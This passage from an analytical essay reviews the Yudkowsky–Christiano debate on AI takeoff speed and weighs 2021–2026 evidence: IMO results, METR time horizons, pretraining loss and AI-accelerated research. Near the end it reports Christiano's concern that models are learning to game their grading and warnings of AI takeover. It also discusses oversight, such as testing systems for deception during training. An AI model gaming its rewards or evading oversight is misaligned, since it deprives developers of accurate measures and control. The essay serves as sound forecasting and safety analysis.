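Including the human researchers also makes the chain-reaction model more favourable to Christiano. Suppose they make one unit of progress in each round, and each unit enables AI to make k more. While k is below 1, the total settles at 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k). That is twice the human output at k = 0.5, ten times at 0.9 and 100 times at 0.99. AI would therefore speed up research greatly before it could keep the process going alone. Whether anyone would have time to react depends on how quickly k rises, which the model doesn't limit.

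A human bottleneck could also hide how close AI is to the threshold. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast until AI learned to do the last tenth. Christiano expects people to be adding only modestly to output by the time they drop out. Yudkowsky thought this a poor description of how cars replaced horses. Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research and then one day that changed.

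Astral Codex Ten mostly sides with Christiano. In some laboratories, interns already do much of the work while a professor solves the hardest problems, so AI that can do two-thirds of AI research seems possible. AI Impacts adds that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. The group would take the feedback argument more seriously if quantitative models of AI research implied very fast growth. Yudkowsky has shown that smooth inputs can produce an explosion, but to answer Christiano he still needs to show that the stage just before it will be too short or too weak to notice.

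### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden jump is the human species. Humans and chimpanzees are closely related and have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear reactors and spacecraft. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The world changed little after the first increase, but the second let one species take it over. If AI follows a similar path, a chimp-level system might earn very little money shortly before a human-level one transforms the world.

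Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture, so it may have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at these things. AI developers want useful systems, so they should find such changes while their systems are still weak. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before opening a sales department. Sales then leap, but few real companies would wait so long.

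*Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) introduced AI Impacts' own collection of arguments on the day Christiano published his essay. AI Impacts answers the argument from the leap in human success in much the same way as Christiano. It also doubts that individual intelligence explains that success, since language lets groups share and build on discoveries. If so, the leap may have come more from communication than from better brains.

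Christiano added a Bayesian argument. Suppose his account of evolution has a 50% chance of being right, and that if it is right, the human leap would be expected even if intelligence is an ordinary technology. Then the leap had at least a 50% chance of happening if intelligence is ordinary, so observing it can at most double the odds that intelligence is special. If his account has only a 10% chance of being right, the odds can rise at most tenfold. Yudkowsky thought that stories which explain away awkward evidence often deserve a low prior probability, so the two can agree on the formula and still draw opposite conclusions.

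Yudkowsky answered more directly that the case still shows what designs are possible. Natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes. It shaped brains for making hand axes and outwitting other people, and those brains turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. So for at least some possible minds, a small change brings a very wide range of new abilities.

That point seems right, and Christiano's reply does not refute it, but it does not settle when developers will find such a change or how capable their systems will be then. Yudkowsky granted that the path should look somewhat different when people are aiming for generality, and he found it "very plausibly true" that AI would first become general while weaker than a human. He did not accept that this weaker AI must then spend years transforming the economy, and Christiano's argument from evolution gives no reason why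 it must.

### Smooth curves in hindsight

Yudkowsky's last objection was that someone can always find a smooth curve afterwards. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the rate of progress is the same.

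A similar disagreement arose over GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have predicted GPT-3's abilities from its perplexity score. Yudkowsky concluded more generally that a smooth trend is of little use to forecasters who don't know where on it the important changes lie.

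Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast things people care about directly, such as the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it or its results on current benchmarks. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. Christiano also objected to Yudkowsky's habit of saying that events had surprised gradualists. He argued that someone who wants credit for a surprise has to say something about it beforehand.

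Both points are fair. A smooth measure can't be used to predict a sudden effect unless someone knows how the two are related, as with the range of aeroplanes before 1919. But Yudkowsky's view was compatible with almost anything happening before the end, including years of steady growth, so ordinary progress could neither confirm nor refute it. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their debate looking for a bet and ended it without one. Some months later they found that their forecasts differed on a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

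### A step or a steep slope

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggested that such arguments rarely change anyone's mind because people have deep intuitions about whether the world is continuous. He thought people form these intuitions over a lifetime of scientific and mathematical reasoning and can usually reinterpret a single surprising result to fit them. He also thought the intuitions lie behind many other disagreements about AI safety.

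Kulveit distinguished a true step from a slope so steep that it looks like a step from far away. On a slope, developers would build AI systems of intermediate ability first, which would help with alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. They could test each system for deception during training and expect to catch clumsy deception before a system became skilled at it. If the results worsened, they could slow down or stop. They might also align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to help align the next one. With a true step, developers would get no such warning and perhaps no second attempt.

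Kulveit did not think continuity made AI safe, because people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood even if developers aligned each system almost perfectly. Astral Codex Ten makes a related point by noting that the face of Mount Everest is continuous but still a bad place to ski.

A commenter asked Kulveit about a hypothetical algorithm that takes one day to reach the level of a preschool child and one more to become superintelligent. It would pass through every level in between, but seemed to the commenter to offer none of the benefits Kulveit had listed. Kulveit answered that the developers would still be choosing to continue training, and could stop if they had fast enough oversight, which an earlier, smaller accident might have persuaded them to install. The commenter thought a year or two was more realistic than a day, but expected even that to be too short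 to solve hard safety problems, and expected competition to rule out a pause.

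## AI progress since 2021 measured against the two views

Yudkowsky and Christiano's one clear disagreement about the near future was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano (2022) recorded their odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and less than a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%, which Christiano decided to treat as exactly 16%.

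At those odds, gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. A gold result would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, which is one bit of evidence. A result short of gold would have favored Christiano by only about an eighth of a bit, because both men thought that outcome likely.

### The Olympiad result

In July 2025, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), exactly the threshold for gold. Both solved the first five problems within the time limits for human contestants, but neither solved the sixth. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the IMO's president confirmed Google's score, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. In July 2021, the median forecast for a first gold by an AI was 2043, and prediction markets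 had priced gold in 2025 as unlikely.

Christiano conceded the bet. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shortly before the contest, he had written that public AI progress in mathematics since 2021 was near the 90th percentile of what he expected. His main worry had been that a conventional theorem prover would win gold in an easy year. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. Language models did win gold, though the problem they failed to solve was a hard one in combinatorics.

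In 2022 Christiano had said that an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He thought it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on gradual increases in model size. But he also thought it would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. Yudkowsky stressed that he had first offered several other questions on which he thought Christiano's view should do better, including whether the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ended.

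During the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky also asked what in Christiano's model prevented theorem proving from falling "in a shocking headline followed by another headline a year later". That is close to what happened. In July 2024 a specialised DeepMind system scored 28 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of that year's gold threshold, and AI systems reached gold a year later. Measured in points, though, the gain between the two years was fairly modest.

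It may have been smaller still, because the 2025 problems were unusual. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared them using a coach's difficulty ratings, which ranged from 5 to 50 for that year's six problems. The five that AI solved were rated 25 or less. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30, and DeepMind's 2024 system had solved one rated 40. Epoch AI concluded that the models had become more reliable but had shown no new ability. The result favours Yudkowsky on how soon AI would reach this level, but it is weak evidence that AI got there by a jump.

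### Through the human range

Christiano's view implies that AI should take a noticeable time to pass from weak to strong human performance, and should be useful along the way. In mathematics the passage was quick. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who noted in July 2025 that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while high-quality research takes months or years. By November 2026 OpenAI had reported groundbreaking mathematical results from one of its models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The sixteen months between the IMO golds and that report are much longer than the hours or days of Yudkowsky's more extreme scenarios, but they left little time for merely good AI mathematicians to change the field before stronger ones arrived.

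METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress on tasks closer to ordinary technical work, most of them in software. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

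METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time was seven months. At that rate, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.8 doublings, or 33 months at the old rate. The models took 20 months, which put them about 13 months ahead of the old trend. This matters a lot for planning, but it is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

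The comparison is rough because the tasks changed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* states that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, too short to measure a horizon of 27 hours. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

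Progress on other measures also sped up, mostly around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four metrics. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the agreement between metrics may partly be an artefact, since capability scales have no natural units and developers train models on tasks like those in the tests.

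Even people who follow these trends closely have underestimated them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR researcher, reports that software engineering forecasts made on 14 January for 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) forecast that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, but a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year. An exponential trend can surprise people without any break in it, which supports both Christiano's description of the curve and Yudkowsky's doubts about how much warning the curve gives.

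### How smooth gains can look sudden

Scores on a single test can rise much faster. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation introduced *ARC-AGI-3*, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve all of the environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

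This is very fast progress, but it is hard to call it a discontinuity, because the test had no earlier trend to compare it with. Test designers also look for tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero. And when a task requires many correct steps in a row, a moderate improvement at each step can raise the score dramatically. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

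| Success per step | Success on a 20-step task | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 98% | 67% | 34 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |

Increasing the success rate per step from 80% to 98% raises success on the whole task from 1% to 67%. The last column shows why time horizons can grow exponentially. Each time a model halves its error rate, it can complete tasks roughly twice as long. This is a simple illustration, because real models can notice and correct mistakes. ARC-AGI-3 may not work this way.

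The same arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities found in larger models but not smaller ones, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On several tasks, accuracy stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the scoring often created this effect. For example, a model adding two long numbers got no credit if one digit was wrong. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

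*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) partly revived the original claim that abilities can appear suddenly. It compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until a model's prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. So the choice of score explains some sudden gains, but perhaps not all of them.

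Partial credit may also be the wrong measure in practice. One false step invalidates a proof, and a company can't leave a job to an AI that fails partway through. Christiano can reasonably say that the underlying skill rose smoothly. But to forecast from that trend, someone would have had to measure the success rate per step and know how many steps the important tasks require.

### A faster fall in pretraining loss

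In February 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster, after a decline that had looked very smooth. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and its loss is the size of the model's prediction errors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of this loss, also called log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The data came from testing 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

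Ten months at the new pace lowers loss by 0.13, which would have taken nearly six years at the old pace. That puts progress about five years ahead of the old trend, half the ten years AI Impacts requires. The gain also came from several models, so it was a change in rate rather than a single jump. If the new pace continued, the gap would reach ten years around October 2027, although by then forecasters would probably treat the new pace as the trend.

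The older line is only a rough summary. overfeed.news gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023. At 0.022 a year, that drop would take more than three and a half years, so loss probably changed little for much of the time between GPT-4 and 2026.

This fits an explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If that is right, the steep fall is partly a catch-up and should level off. gw treats this as the leading explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

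Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of ability, indexes that combine many test results, did not change pace at the same time. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points to another limitation, which is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results.

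Yudkowsky had argued that a smooth curve can hide an abrupt change in what AI can do. Here the loss curve bent sharply while the broad indexes did not. In mathematics, though, the level of loss may have mattered a great deal. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI found that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the 2026 pace, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months, whereas at the earlier pace it would have taken about three years. The prediction is useful for testing the two views because OpenAI specified the loss in advance, though people could still disagree about whether the resulting abilities are "transformative".

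### AI's contribution to AI research

The arguments of 2021 depended heavily on what happens when AI starts to speed up its own development. Direct evidence on this existed by late 2026, but AI companies controlled most of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the conclusions METR reached after examining Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It thought AI's work on AI research had probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

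Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about how to interpret it.

In the chain-reaction model, growth becomes self-sustaining when k, the further progress that AI makes from each unit of progress, reaches 1. The model gives a rough idea of how close these figures are to that point. A doubling in speed puts k at 0.5 if AI caused all of it, and METR's range puts k between about 0.2 and 0.7. The true value could be lower, because AI caused only part of the acceleration, or higher, because AI was already helping during the comparison period.

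Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence strongly suggests that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he expected. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. The doubling in speed shows that computing power was not yet a severe constraint, but it could become one later.

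Evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) describes a company report that found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. On 29 November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

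Both statements can be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the work while overall progress stays on trend. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and neither source shows what would have happened without AI.

The amount of code is also a poor guide. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa estimates from this figure that, under standard economic assumptions, AI makes individual researchers a little over twice as productive. Another note found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

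Progress so far looks more like Christiano's account. A period in which AI roughly doubles the speed of research is the kind of intermediate stage he expected. Yudkowsky could still be right that the stage will be too short to help. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

### Why economic output has not settled the matter

Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and nothing like that has begun. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%.

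Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual level until a sudden end, so these figures fit his view. They also fit Christiano's if the faster growth is still to come. Ordinary growth will count against Christiano's view only if AI transforms the world without a four-year doubling first. Sustained growth near 19% would count strongly against Yudkowsky's.

In a later comment, Christiano used a simple model to show how close the outcome might be. Suppose AI can replace people completely, so total output is what people and AI produce combined. If AI's output triples every year, total output first doubles in a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI's output would have grown from about 1% of people's to 100%. With ordinary growth added, total output would have slightly more than doubled over those four years, so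 the takeoff would count as slow.

The result changes if AI's output grows faster than that. Fortune reported in November 2026 (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If all AI output grew twelvefold a year, as Anthropic's revenue did, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only a tenth as much as people. Total output would have risen by about a quarter in the four years before that, mostly through ordinary growth.

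That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI output had followed a steady exponential curve. Revenue is not the same as output, and Anthropic's annualised sales are still less than a tenth of 1% of the world economy. Sales growth has also slowed, although the latest quarterly rate of 47% still compounds to almost fivefold a year. Christiano thought several factors would make takeoff slower than in the model, especially that AI and people are more productive together. Even so, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this definition to 40–50%. He put most of that on cases close to the boundary, and less than 10% on the most abrupt scenarios.

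### Positions in 2025 and 2026

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. Their argument relies on a threshold in the consequences of failure. Engineers can learn from their failures until an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but after that a failure leaves nobody to try again. That threshold would exist even if AI's abilities rose smoothly, so evidence of gradual progress does not by itself refute their argument. It matters more whether lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones.

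AI companies' recent proposals assume, at least to some extent, that AI abilities develop gradually. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, Pachocki wants AI developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan supports shared limits but thinks loss alone would be an inadequate basis for them. Such limits can work only if there are intermediate levels at which to stop and dangerous abilities don't arrive between one measurement and the next.

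Although Christiano's view is labeled "slow takeoff", he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (Forbes Australia, November 2026). He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

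A takeover differs from a takeoff, and gradual progress could lead to a takeover. But a takeover by late 2029 would leave little time for the economic change that Christiano once expected to come first. A four-year doubling of world output that ended then would have begun in late 2025. The first of those years has already passed with roughly normal growth, so output would have to grow by an average of about 25% a year over the remaining three.
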